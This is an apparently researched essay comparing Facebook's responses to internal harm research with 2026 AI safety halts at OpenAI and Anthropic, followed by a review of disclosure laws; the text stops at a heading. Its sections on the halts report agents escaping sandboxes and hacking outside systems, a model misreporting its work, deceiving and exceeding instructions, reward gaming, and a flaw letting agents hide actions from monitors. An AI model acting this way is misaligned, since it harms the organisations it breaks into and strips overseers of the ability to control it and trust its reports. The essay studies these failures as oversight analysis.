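Advertising gives OpenAI a new reason to want longer conversations. Suppose each answer costs OpenAI 1 cent and earns 2 cents from an ad. If a free user goes from 500 answers a month to 1,000, OpenAI's profit on that person rises from $5 to $10. If a subscriber on an ad-free $20 plan does the same, its profit falls from $15 to $10. These numbers are invented, and real ads don't appear under every answer. OpenAI also had such a reason before ads, since daily return visits counted in HH's favour ten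 months before ChatGPT carried any.

A few weeks before Hitzig resigned, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ads would never influence answers, that it would keep conversations private from advertisers and never sell user data to them, and that users could turn off personalisation. It said it would put trust ahead of revenue and that advertising would support its mission of wide access. It also wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." OpenAI could keep that promise and still pursue the goal in the Code Orange memo, since someone who opens the app for one minute still counts as a daily user.

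Hitzig's essay is a forecast, and she did not say that OpenAI had suppressed a finding. She cited press reports for her claim that the company already optimised for daily use. Her closest remark to an inside disclosure was that OpenAI "seems to have stopped asking the questions I’d joined to help answer". If so, the company may be avoiding research it does not want, but she gave no example of a study it had refused. The evidence about Facebook's Project Mercury is much stronger because it includes slides reporting a result.

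OpenAI's actions since then give her forecast some support. At launch, it barred ads from conversations about sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, reported in August that OpenAI had begun accepting some health and finance advertisers and had changed its ad rules four times since March. OpenAI could accept a health company's ad without showing it beside a conversation about an illness, so this alone doesn't break the original rule. OpenAI had also said from the start that it would expand as its safeguards improved.

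In October the news site 404 Media tested the system and found that advertisers could upload email addresses and phone numbers to reach particular people. The Insider's *Реклама в ChatGPT подбирается по личным данным пользователей, которые загружают рекламодатели* reports that a list needs more than 25,000 matching accounts, and that OpenAI doesn't tell advertisers who matched. Users who turn off personalisation can still see ads chosen to fit the current conversation. From 30 October OpenAI's software could also rewrite an ad to suit the conversation unless the advertiser opted out, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Ads Turns On Automatic Ad Changes By Default*.

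None of this contradicts the promise that ads don't influence answers. But an ad written for someone who has just described money troubles could manipulate them even if the answer above it is impartial, and manipulation was Hitzig's main fear. OpenAI's published evidence doesn't settle whether this happens. The company reported in an update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that the ads had no effect on its measures of trust and that few people dismissed them, but a persuasive ad that exploited someone's worries might also get few dismissals.

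OpenAI's executives say the principles still hold. In AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*, Benji Shomair, who helped build Meta's advertising business and now runs monetisation at OpenAI, said the principles shape every product decision and that the company refuses some of its partners' requests. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* suggests that the principles will really be tested when the company's target of $2.5 billion in advertising revenue gets harder to reach.

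Hitzig wanted an independent board with binding power over which conversations OpenAI could use for advertising. She mentioned Meta's Oversight Board as a partial precedent, though she noted criticism of its effectiveness. The Oversight Board rules on individual posts, whereas a board for ChatGPT would need power over the advertising system.

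## Releases and training halted on safety findings in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training because their models had behaved dangerously, and OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model. Facebook's executives had usually wanted remedies that barely reduced engagement, if at all, so these halts are the best evidence that frontier AI developers don't have to repeat its history. But several came only after models had broken into other organisations' computers, and most of what outsiders know about the halts comes from the companies.

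The incidents involved agents, AI models that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers usually test agents' hacking ability in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that is supposed to keep them off the internet.

| Halt | Finding | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | A model was gaming its training rewards | Anthropic went back to an earlier version | Three days of training lost |
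| Anthropic, April | Many training tasks were faulty | Changes to training tasks | About a month |
| OpenAI, July and August | Models broke into another company | Training of models meant for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| Anthropic, summer | Models got into real systems during tests | Outside hacking tests and riskier training | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI, September | A model reached the internet | Training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days |
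| OpenAI, September | A new model exceeded its instructions and misreported its work | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |

### The July breach and OpenAI's first pause

In July, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

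Seetharaman reported for Reuters that OpenAI had paused "much of its model development". OpenAI describes a narrower pause, and it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. But according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned training run did not restart until 28 August, more than five weeks after it discovered the breach.

The public learned of the two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not quantify the delays. It estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

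OpenAI also adopted a rule that staff must pause a training run or evaluation if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false (Forlini, 2026). This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas Zuckerberg put it on those who feared harm when he rejected the ban on surgery-style filters in 2020.

### When OpenAI knew, and whom it told

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and disclosed it the next day. The disclosure was fast, but the breach was already public, so OpenAI could not have kept the whole matter private.

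OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May, about seven weeks before Hugging Face's announcement. In early July, the agents caused an outage. The security team closed some of the gaps the agents had used, and the hacking tests resumed. But the leaders handling the outage did not know what the messages meant.

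In the Sparing Sharing dispute, Facebook executives heard the finding and chose to weaken the remedy. OpenAI's problem was closer to Haugen's complaint that she knew of no way to raise national security risks outside her chain of command. A company's willingness to pause doesn't help if the people who notice a danger can't report it to someone with the authority to stop the work. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

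OpenAI also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The company made this estimate in hindsight, but it suggests that the lack of monitoring was avoidable. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests.

OpenAI was slower to tell the Australian government about another incident. Rai (2026) mentions in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that an experimental model had accessed an Australian health system database. OpenAI learned of the intrusion into the government portal in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, a delay of at least ten days and possibly almost six weeks. OpenAI may have spent some of that time confirming what had happened, but a government needs an early warning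 to check its own systems, and OpenAI could have sent one before it finished investigating.

By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Many might never have found out otherwise, and each notice exposed OpenAI to complaints or lawsuits. Facebook was much less forthcoming when it answered the Senate's questions about its research on teenagers.

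### The delay of GPT-6 Astra

While OpenAI was investigating the breach, it was also testing a new model, GPT-6 Astra, which had played no part in the breach. On 7 August the company announced that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay to Astra's release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

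Further tests confirmed the Critical rating, but OpenAI concluded that its safeguards reduced the danger enough for a release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the launch on 3 September, 27 days after the warning.

There was some evidence for that judgement. In a test modelled on the July incident, OpenAI gave models its hardest hacking tasks and a chance to attack surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests when OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI relied on separate software to catch the roughly one in twelve that Astra didn't refuse.

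OpenAI also accepted a commercial cost by initially limiting Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, although it regarded sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). Facebook had rarely accepted a comparable restriction on a product it was trying to sell. But OpenAI itself set the standard, ran the tests and decided that Astra had passed, while its new revenue chief was waiting to sell the product.

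### The second pause

On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its latest models. Hours earlier it had disclosed that agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions, for example by posting public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. The Associated Press reported the two announcements together in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

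OpenAI later attributed the pause to a different trigger, a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days. Counting back puts the start at 20 September, five days before the announcement.

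During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet by combining weaknesses. OpenAI fixed the problems before restarting training, and said it had found no easy way to escape that would also have hidden the agents' activity from its monitors.

These 11 days were productive, but they make the first pause look less thorough. OpenAI had restarted its largest run on 28 August, believing the new security requirements were in place. Less than four weeks later, it had to stop again because of a simple configuration error. OpenAI could have run the same escape exercise for longer before restarting in August, though no company can promise that a sandbox has no flaws.

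OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the reviewers found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

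### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September, with training still paused, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release this successor to GPT-6 Astra in October, in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. In internal tests, it was more deceptive than its predecessor, didn't always report accurately what it had done, and went beyond its assigned tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had done worse in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

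The model had also improved in one respect. Jain acknowledged that it was less inclined to give up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Persistence makes an agent more useful, but it had also contributed to the July breach, when agents kept looking for ways around tasks they could not solve.

After a 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter users, OpenAI promised that faults such as deception could block a launch. Its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest sign that it meant this. The testers also had evaluations to cite this time, which helped.

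Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was an easier decision than holding back the flattering update would have been, though, because users had liked that update. A business that hands its accounts to an agent will be angry if the agent changes records without permission and then gives a false report, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to hold the model back. It could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

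### Anthropic's halts

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July the company reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained access to real computer systems. The models were taking hacking tests without their usual safeguards, in an outside organisation's environment that had an open internet connection by mistake. Five days later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another incident from its own work.

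Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused internal hacking tests. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed the tests and most of the training, but some high-risk training tasks remained on hold until staff could review them.

Anthropic blamed the models' behavior as well as the faulty connection, though it could have blamed only the connection. It wrote that the models had been willing to take harmful actions for a narrow goal, and might have explained away signs that the systems they were attacking were real. This behavior is harder to fix than the connection, because repairing a sandbox does not change how a model behaves.

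In February, before any of these incidents, Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was gaming its rewards. For example, it added more and more disclaimers to its answers because a reward meant to encourage honesty favoured them. Going back to an earlier version removed this behaviour, and Anthropic changed the training tasks so that the model would not learn it again.

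By spring, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. It froze changes to the tasks for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use as having faults, such as being possible to pass only by cheating. In a separate security effort, it reassigned about 150 product engineers and paused most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their previous work.

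The reviews still missed some problems. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, so faulty tasks stayed in training longer. The security push also missed tests run by outside organisations, and the July incidents happened in those tests.

To study whether such faults could make a model dangerous, Anthropic then deliberately trained one on 80 real training tasks that models had cheated on or could have. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before that training, and several public Claude models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment can't show how much harm a small share of faulty tasks does, because Anthropic used only faulty tasks in this part of the training. But the company published a result linking mistakes in its own training to dangerous behaviour, whereas Meta had declined to publish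 its findings from Project Mercury.

Anthropic's public statements were less consistent. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in mid-August Anthropic was insisting its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Its pause of higher-risk training was probably still in effect then, or had only just ended. The statement and the pause are compatible if Anthropic meant its work as a whole, but someone who heard only the statement would not have guessed that it had paused anything.

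### How voluntary the halts were

OpenAI and Anthropic presented these halts as their own decisions. Their announcements do not name the executives who made the decisions, and Jain is the only official to have explained a halt in detail. But both companies were under pressure. Members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would dislike another breach more than a delay.

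OpenAI also had to protect itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had got into OpenAI's own research systems, so continuing as before would have put its work at risk. Facebook's ranking formula, by contrast, harmed users and people outside the company, while the extra comments helped the business.

Facebook had also made concessions under pressure. It paused plans for a children's version of Instagram after the Journal's articles. It took emergency measures around the 2020 election, but withdrew many of them once it judged that the danger had passed. OpenAI, by contrast, made stricter isolation and monitoring a condition of restarting its training, so the pause brought lasting constraints as well as a delay.

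OpenAI was under some pressure to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, even though nobody outside the company had caught the model doing anything wrong. Three days earlier, OpenAI had promised to resume training only when it had better safeguards, so releasing a model that ignored limits on its authority would have been awkward. Anthropic's decisions in February and April came before that summer's incidents, so they are better evidence that a developer will slow down without a scandal. But they were smaller, and the details come from a post Anthropic published in August, when it had good reason to describe its earlier caution.

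Meta provides the least information. In early August it disclosed that a model under development had hacked an outside system after a testing company made a configuration mistake. In September Zuckerberg cited Meta's delay of one of its Muse models over safety and security, according to ETV Bharat. He did so while suggesting that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, so the delay supported his argument that companies could manage the risk themselves.

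### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company in advance to stop training more powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, the same month it discarded three days of training.

According to Security Careers Help, which cites TIME, Anthropic now promises to be more open about risks and to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. It will delay development only if it both considers itself the leader in AI and believes the risk of catastrophe is significant. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets out public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and government policy.

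Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one developer might not make the world safer if others carried on without strong protections. This argument is serious because if the most careful company stops for a year, less careful ones may build the most capable models and set the standard others must compete with.

But every company in a close race can make the same argument. Suppose two developers have models of about equal ability, each believes the other is slightly ahead, and both think the risk of catastrophe is significant. Neither would have to pause under Anthropic's new rule, although both would have stopped under the old one.

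The revision didn't prevent Anthropic from halting work that summer, and those halts lasted weeks. The old pledge would have mattered more if adequate safeguards had taken a year to build. It also gave staff a rule to cite when they wanted to stop, so they didn't have to persuade executives in the middle of a race.

In August Anthropic called for the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible. This would address Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, because its competitors would have to slow down too. Outsiders would also have to check when training stopped and restarted, whereas OpenAI had told the public about its own halt and restart only afterwards.

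## What the cases have in common, and how far the comparison with AI developers holds

When Facebook's researchers found a harm, the company usually weakened, delayed or rejected the remedy they wanted. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic mostly stopped the work that had caused the problem. In the table, "good" evidence means an experiment or a direct record of what happened, "fair" means surveys, estimates or individual examples, and "weak" means opinions or impressions. These grades are judgements, and another reader might grade several cases differently.

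| Case and finding | Evidence | Remedy | Measured cost | Who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German groups, 2016: recommendations led to 64% of joins to extremist groups | Fair | None recorded | – | Unknown | Later promises, poorly kept |
| Sparing Sharing, 2017: hyperactive users skewed ranking | Good | Count their activity for less | Not reported | Zuckerberg | Adopted at one-fifth strength |
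| Political clickbait: misleading headlines won it reach | Unknown | Stricter demotion | Not reported | Cross-department review | Blocked |
| Common Ground, 2018: some groups fed hostility | Weak | Milder group features | Not measured | Not reported | Turned down |
| Honduras, 2018–19: the president's staff ran fake supporters | Good | Remove the network | Staff time | Integrity managers | Removed after 11½ months |
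| Compulsive use, 2018–19: it harmed 12.5% of users | Fair | Breaks, fewer notifications | Not reported | Not reported | Partly adopted |
| Angry reactions, 2019–20: they clustered on false and toxic posts | Good | Give them no weight | None found | Not named | Adopted after 14 months |
| Deep reshares, 2019–21: long chains carried many falsehoods | Fair | Slow them permanently | Not reported | Senior leaders | Temporary limit |
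| Surgery filters, 2019–20: experts feared harm to girls | Weak | Keep the ban | Some growth, size unpublished | Zuckerberg | Allowed but not recommended |
| Appearance comparison, 2019–21: many girls saw posts that made them feel worse | Fair | Show fewer such posts | Not reported | Not reported | Not adopted, a state alleges |
| Downstream credit, 2020: ranking favoured rumours likely to start arguments | Good | Remove it everywhere | Not reported | Zuckerberg | Mainly civic and health posts |
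| "Bad for the world", 2020: users rated widely seen posts worse | Good | Strong demotion | Fewer visits, size unpublished | Not named | Weaker version adopted |
| "Correct the record", 2020: users had interacted with false stories | Unknown | Send them a fact-check | Not reported | Policy executives, reportedly | Vetoed |
| Hate bait, 2020: some permitted posts drew hateful comments | Unknown | Demote them everywhere | Not reported | Policy executives, reportedly | Groups only |
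| Election claims, 2020: prominent accounts spread falsehoods | Unknown | Limit the claims | Not reported | Senior leaders | Rejected |
| Political influence, 2020: policy staff intervened for large publishers | Fair | Separate content rules from government relations | Not measured | Not reported | Not adopted |
| Project Mercury, 2020: a week away improved mood | Fair | Finish the study | Not reported | Not named | Stopped |
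| Hidden likes, 2020–21: hiding counts cut negative comparison by about 2% | Good | Hide them by default | Some revenue, size unpublished | Zuckerberg and Instagram's leaders | Optional setting |
| Cross-check, to 2021: protected accounts' rule-breaking posts stayed up | Good | None recorded before the leak | – | Meta's leaders | Changed after outside review |
| Bad experiences, 2021: 13% of users aged 13 to 15 got unwanted sexual advances in a week | Fair | A button to flag them | Not reported | Senior leaders | Still missing in 2023 |
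| Virtual reality, from 2022: children faced sexual demands | Disputed | None recorded | – | Lawyers, allegedly | Evidence erased, allegedly |
| Self-harm content, 2023: teenagers saw more of it than adults | Good | Stricter teen settings | Not reported | Instagram's leaders | Adopted in 2024 |
| OpenAI, April 2025: testers found an update too flattering | Weak | Hold the release | Not reported | Not named | Released, withdrawn within days |
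| Anthropic, February 2026: a model gamed its rewards | Good | Return to an earlier version | Three days of training | Not named | Adopted |
| Anthropic, April 2026: many training tasks were faulty | Good | Freeze changes to tasks | About a month | Not named | Adopted |
| OpenAI, July 2026: models broke into Hugging Face | Good | Pause training | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Not named | Adopted |
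| Anthropic, summer 2026: models entered real systems | Good | Pause outside hacking tests and riskier training | Several weeks for the training | Not named | Adopted |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026: dangerous hacking ability | Good | Delay and restrict it | 27 days from warning to release | Not named | Released with limits |
| OpenAI, September 2026: a model reached the internet | Good | Pause training | 11 days | Not named | Adopted |
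| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026: it misreported its work | Good | Cancel the release | Not reported | Not named | Shelved |

### Four explanations of Facebook's decisions

Staff had proposed a specific remedy in 19 of the 22 Facebook cases. The company adopted three of these remedies in full after long delays, and eight in a weaker or narrower form. It rejected or never adopted the other eight.

Critics most often say that Facebook put growth first. In five of the 19 cases, internal documents give a loss of activity, growth or revenue as a reason to hesitate. These cases are the downstream credit, the "bad for the world" model, hidden likes, the surgery filters and Common Ground, whose members called some of their ideas "antigrowth". But growth can't explain the slow response in Honduras, where the fake network was too small to affect the company's numbers. It also fits the case of the angry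 emoji poorly, because removing the emoji's weight in ranking did not reduce activity.

It's also hard to say how much growth Facebook was protecting, because published accounts give no figure for the loss in any of these cases. An executive who rejects a change may be protecting the business if it would cut visits by 5%, but is giving the harm almost no weight if it would cut them by 0.01%. The documents rarely show which was the case.

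Weak evidence explains more of Facebook's decisions to reject remedies than the company's critics usually allow. Facebook adopted at least part of all seven remedies that had good evidence behind them, but only four of the other 12. The surgery filters are the best example, since Zuckerberg said he had seen no data on harm and nobody had measured the filters' effects. But the influence could also run the other way, because staff needed permission to run an A/B test and executives may have allowed tests mainly of ideas they were already willing to consider. Facebook also rarely adopted a remedy in full, even when the evidence was good. Nobody who objected to Sparing Sharing is recorded as disputing that hyperactive users had far more influence than others, yet Zuckerberg still cut the change by 80%.

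A third explanation is that the remedies did little. This fits hidden likes, and Rosen said the same of "correct the record". It doesn't fit deep reshares, where a data scientist expected a limit to halve political misinformation in photos, or the stronger "bad for the world" model, which worked better than the version Facebook chose. If anything, ineffective remedies were easier to adopt, because a remedy that hardly changes what people do also does little harm to the business. Facebook readily launched reminders for compulsive users, although the reminders did not solve the problem for the users researchers later interviewed.

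Fear of political attack explains about six cases: political clickbait, Sparing Sharing, "correct the record", hate bait, the interventions for publishers and, probably, the refusal to limit election claims. It explains little about Instagram, since no political party would have accused the company of bias for hiding likes.

Growth and politics rarely explain the same case. Growth came up mostly at Instagram and in general ranking changes, and politics in changes that would have affected conservative accounts more. Together they cover 11 of the 19 cases. The other eight have a different recorded reason, such as a shortage of investigators for Honduras, or none. In many of the 11, the people who could refuse a remedy were also responsible for the growth or political relationships it would hurt. Kaplan's department, for example, had to keep politicians content and also reviewed the changes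 most likely to anger them.

### How leaks and announcements distort the count

Only three of the 19 cases ended in full acceptance, but the cases probably aren't typical, because whistleblowers and plaintiffs' lawyers look for the studies that executives ignored.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Facebook's researchers made 200 proposals and executives accepted 140. If half of the refusals became public but only a tenth of the acceptances did, outsiders would see 30 refusals and 14 acceptances. They would conclude that Facebook refused 68% of the proposals, when it refused 30%.

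The eight partial acceptances are significant because the record is skewed towards refusals. Some were close to refusals in practice, such as the optional setting for hidden likes, which reached fewer than 1% of users. Removing the downstream credit from civic and health posts was a larger concession, because false posts on those subjects can do serious damage.

The record also leaves out refusals that nobody put in writing, which Zhang suspected were common, and ideas that employees dropped before anyone could refuse them.

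For the AI developers, the bias is in the opposite direction, because the companies themselves disclosed most of the halts. If OpenAI overruled a safety team in 2026 and nobody outside noticed, that case is missing from the table. The only AI case in which a company released a model despite its testers' doubts became public because users could see the fault themselves. Facebook would also look much better if Rosen's 2020 list of improvements were the only source. The AI developers adopted seven of eight remedies and Facebook adopted three of 19, but these biases make the difference weak evidence of which industry listens more to its researchers.

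### What staff lose when a company disperses their team

Facebook, Meta and OpenAI all said that members of the teams they closed would do similar work elsewhere. Even if they do, the work can become less effective, because the staff can lose a leader who argues for them, a budget, and the freedom to choose which problems to work on.

Interviews with responsible-AI staff, who work to find and reduce ethical problems in their companies' AI products, suggest that these losses matter. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) found that such staff often lacked authority and resources because leaders had not really committed to the work. They became "ethics entrepreneurs", in the study's term, and relied on interpersonal skills to win colleagues over. Where a company had no formal ethics review early in development, individual staff had to get products changed themselves.

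The researchers also spoke to Siva, whose job had nothing directly to do with ethics. He described a well-organised process in which teams had their own standards and reviewed each launch against metrics. He flatly denied ever noticing an ethics or fairness problem close to a launch or afterwards. His products may have been harmless, but a person can also follow every step of a launch process and see no ethical problem because no step involves looking for one. A company that moves its specialists into product teams is relying on them to keep looking for such problems while their new managers judge them by the launch.

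An earlier interview study, *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), reports that ill-informed arguments about performance trade-offs dominated company-wide discussions of responsible AI. The practitioners interviewed hoped for shared metrics and processes to evaluate their projects, and for a definition of results that included effects on society. The departing Facebook data scientist made a similar request when he asked teams to state how much engagement they would give up. The study also found evidence for looser arrangements, since most participants with official responsible-AI roles said they benefited from being able to shape their own jobs.

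The ethnographers Emanuel Moss and Jacob Metcalf observed and interviewed "ethics owners" in Silicon Valley. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), they held posts at many levels and worked across divisions, so they had to be good at navigating the company's structure. A reorganisation makes some of what they have learned about that structure useless, because the colleagues who used to agree to their requests have moved too.

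All three studies rely heavily on what staff said about themselves, and someone who lost an argument may prefer to blame the organisation. None of the studies followed a team through a break-up, but they suggest looking at what staff can still do without another department's permission. On that test, OpenAI's reorganisation of July 2026 looks better than its critics feared, because the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds two months later. The break-up of Superalignment looks worse because, although its researchers could continue their work in other teams, they no longer had a leader to demand the computing power OpenAI had promised them.

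### Where the two industries differ

A ranking change at Facebook was one of many small adjustments to a service that was already running, whereas a new AI model has a release date. Safety staff therefore know the deadline for raising objections, and customers and officials know when to ask how the model was tested.

The US government has also begun to influence model releases. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes an order in which President Trump asked developers to submit advanced models for voluntary federal review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. That month his administration asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. It also imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from the public. It lifted the controls by the end of June but reserved the right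 to reconsider.

Facebook's ranking never faced a check of this kind. But members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls, and when the limits of officials' power are unclear, a developer has a strong motive to keep them content. Facebook's policy staff weakened integrity work because they feared hearings and accusations of bias, and an AI developer that could lose a product overnight has more to fear than they did.

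The industries also differ in who suffers from a fault. An agent that escaped or lied about its work would also hurt its developer, so the developer has selfish reasons to act. A chatbot that flatters lonely people is more like Facebook's feed, because the user bears the harm and keeps coming back. Facebook's history is therefore a better guide to how OpenAI will treat ChatGPT's effects on its users than to how it will treat an escaped agent.

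Outsiders can test a chatbot far more easily than they could test News Feed. Anyone can type the same question into two versions of ChatGPT and compare the answers, whereas The Markup needed a large panel of users to find out which groups Facebook was recommending. But outsiders can't test a model that a developer uses only internally, and they can't see how months of private conversations affect a person.

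At Facebook, A/B tests measured lost visits within days, while the evidence of harm to users came from surveys that executives could dispute. AI developers have partly reversed this for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI could report how often its models attacked surrounding systems in tests, but gave no figure for how much its first pause set it back. Harm to users is still harder to measure than lost use. Sycophancy tests have narrowed that gap since the flattering update, though a test of single answers can miss harm that builds up over many conversations.

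### What the law requires AI developers to disclose

Facebook had no general duty to tell a regulator what its researchers found about its products. The largest AI developers now have such duties, mainly for extreme risks.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has enacted SB 315, and the European Union has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models since August 2026.

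| Law | Starts | Main disclosures | Deadline for reporting incidents | Independent check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Public safety framework; summary of risk assessments at each release; confidential summaries on internal use | 15 days | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same, plus a statement of ownership | 72 hours | None required | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
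| Illinois SB 315 | Framework and audits in January 2028 | Much the same, plus a redacted audit report | 72 hours | Yearly audit | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| EU AI Act | Enforcement since August 2026 | Technical documentation, a public summary of training data, and answers to the regulator's questions | Without undue delay | Regulator may test the model | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

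The three state laws share most of their definitions, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. Their strictest duties apply to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escaping control.

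If an AI developer's researchers found that a new chatbot makes delusions worse, the state laws would not require the company to disclose the finding, because the harm would consist of many separate cases and probably none would meet the definition. For the same reason, the laws would not require a company to disclose a study like Instagram's research on teenage girls.

Even the July breach of Hugging Face might not have been reportable under California's rules. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and only if the deception shows that catastrophe has become materially more likely. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking ability when they escaped, so lawyers could argue either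 way about whether the breach qualifies.

Another gap is that California's law requires a developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments only when it releases a model. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so it didn't have to tell the public what its tests had found. If the company assessed the catastrophic risk of using the model internally, it had to send a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services whatever the assessment concluded, but those summaries are confidential.

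Incident reports are confidential too, because the three states exempt them from public records requests. California plans to publish a yearly summary without company names from January 2027. Developers may also remove trade secrets and security details from their public documents, but they must explain what kind of material they removed and keep the originals for five years. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model escaped could help someone repeat it. But a state official could know about a danger for years without the public ever hearing of it.

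California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A similar rule would have been useful when the Senate questioned Facebook about depression, but California's law does not cover that danger.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes furthest in requiring an outside check. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year who has no financial interest in the company and can see unredacted documents. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has given the senior staff responsible for them enough power, which is close to what responsible-AI staff said they lacked.

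The auditor checks only whether the company obeys the law's disclosure rules and its own safety framework, so a company can pass while overlooking a danger its framework doesn't cover. The company may also stop the auditor from taking notes or copying files. The attorney general can ask for the report, with the redactions the law allows. Under Meta's settlement, by contrast, the auditor can report directly to a committee of attorneys general.

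New York's legislators also considered requiring audits, but the final version of their law left out both third-party audits and whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does require a company to describe "in detail" how it handles catastrophic risks, a phrase that California's law lacks. That could make it harder to satisfy the law with a page of general promises.

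### The European Union's power to ask

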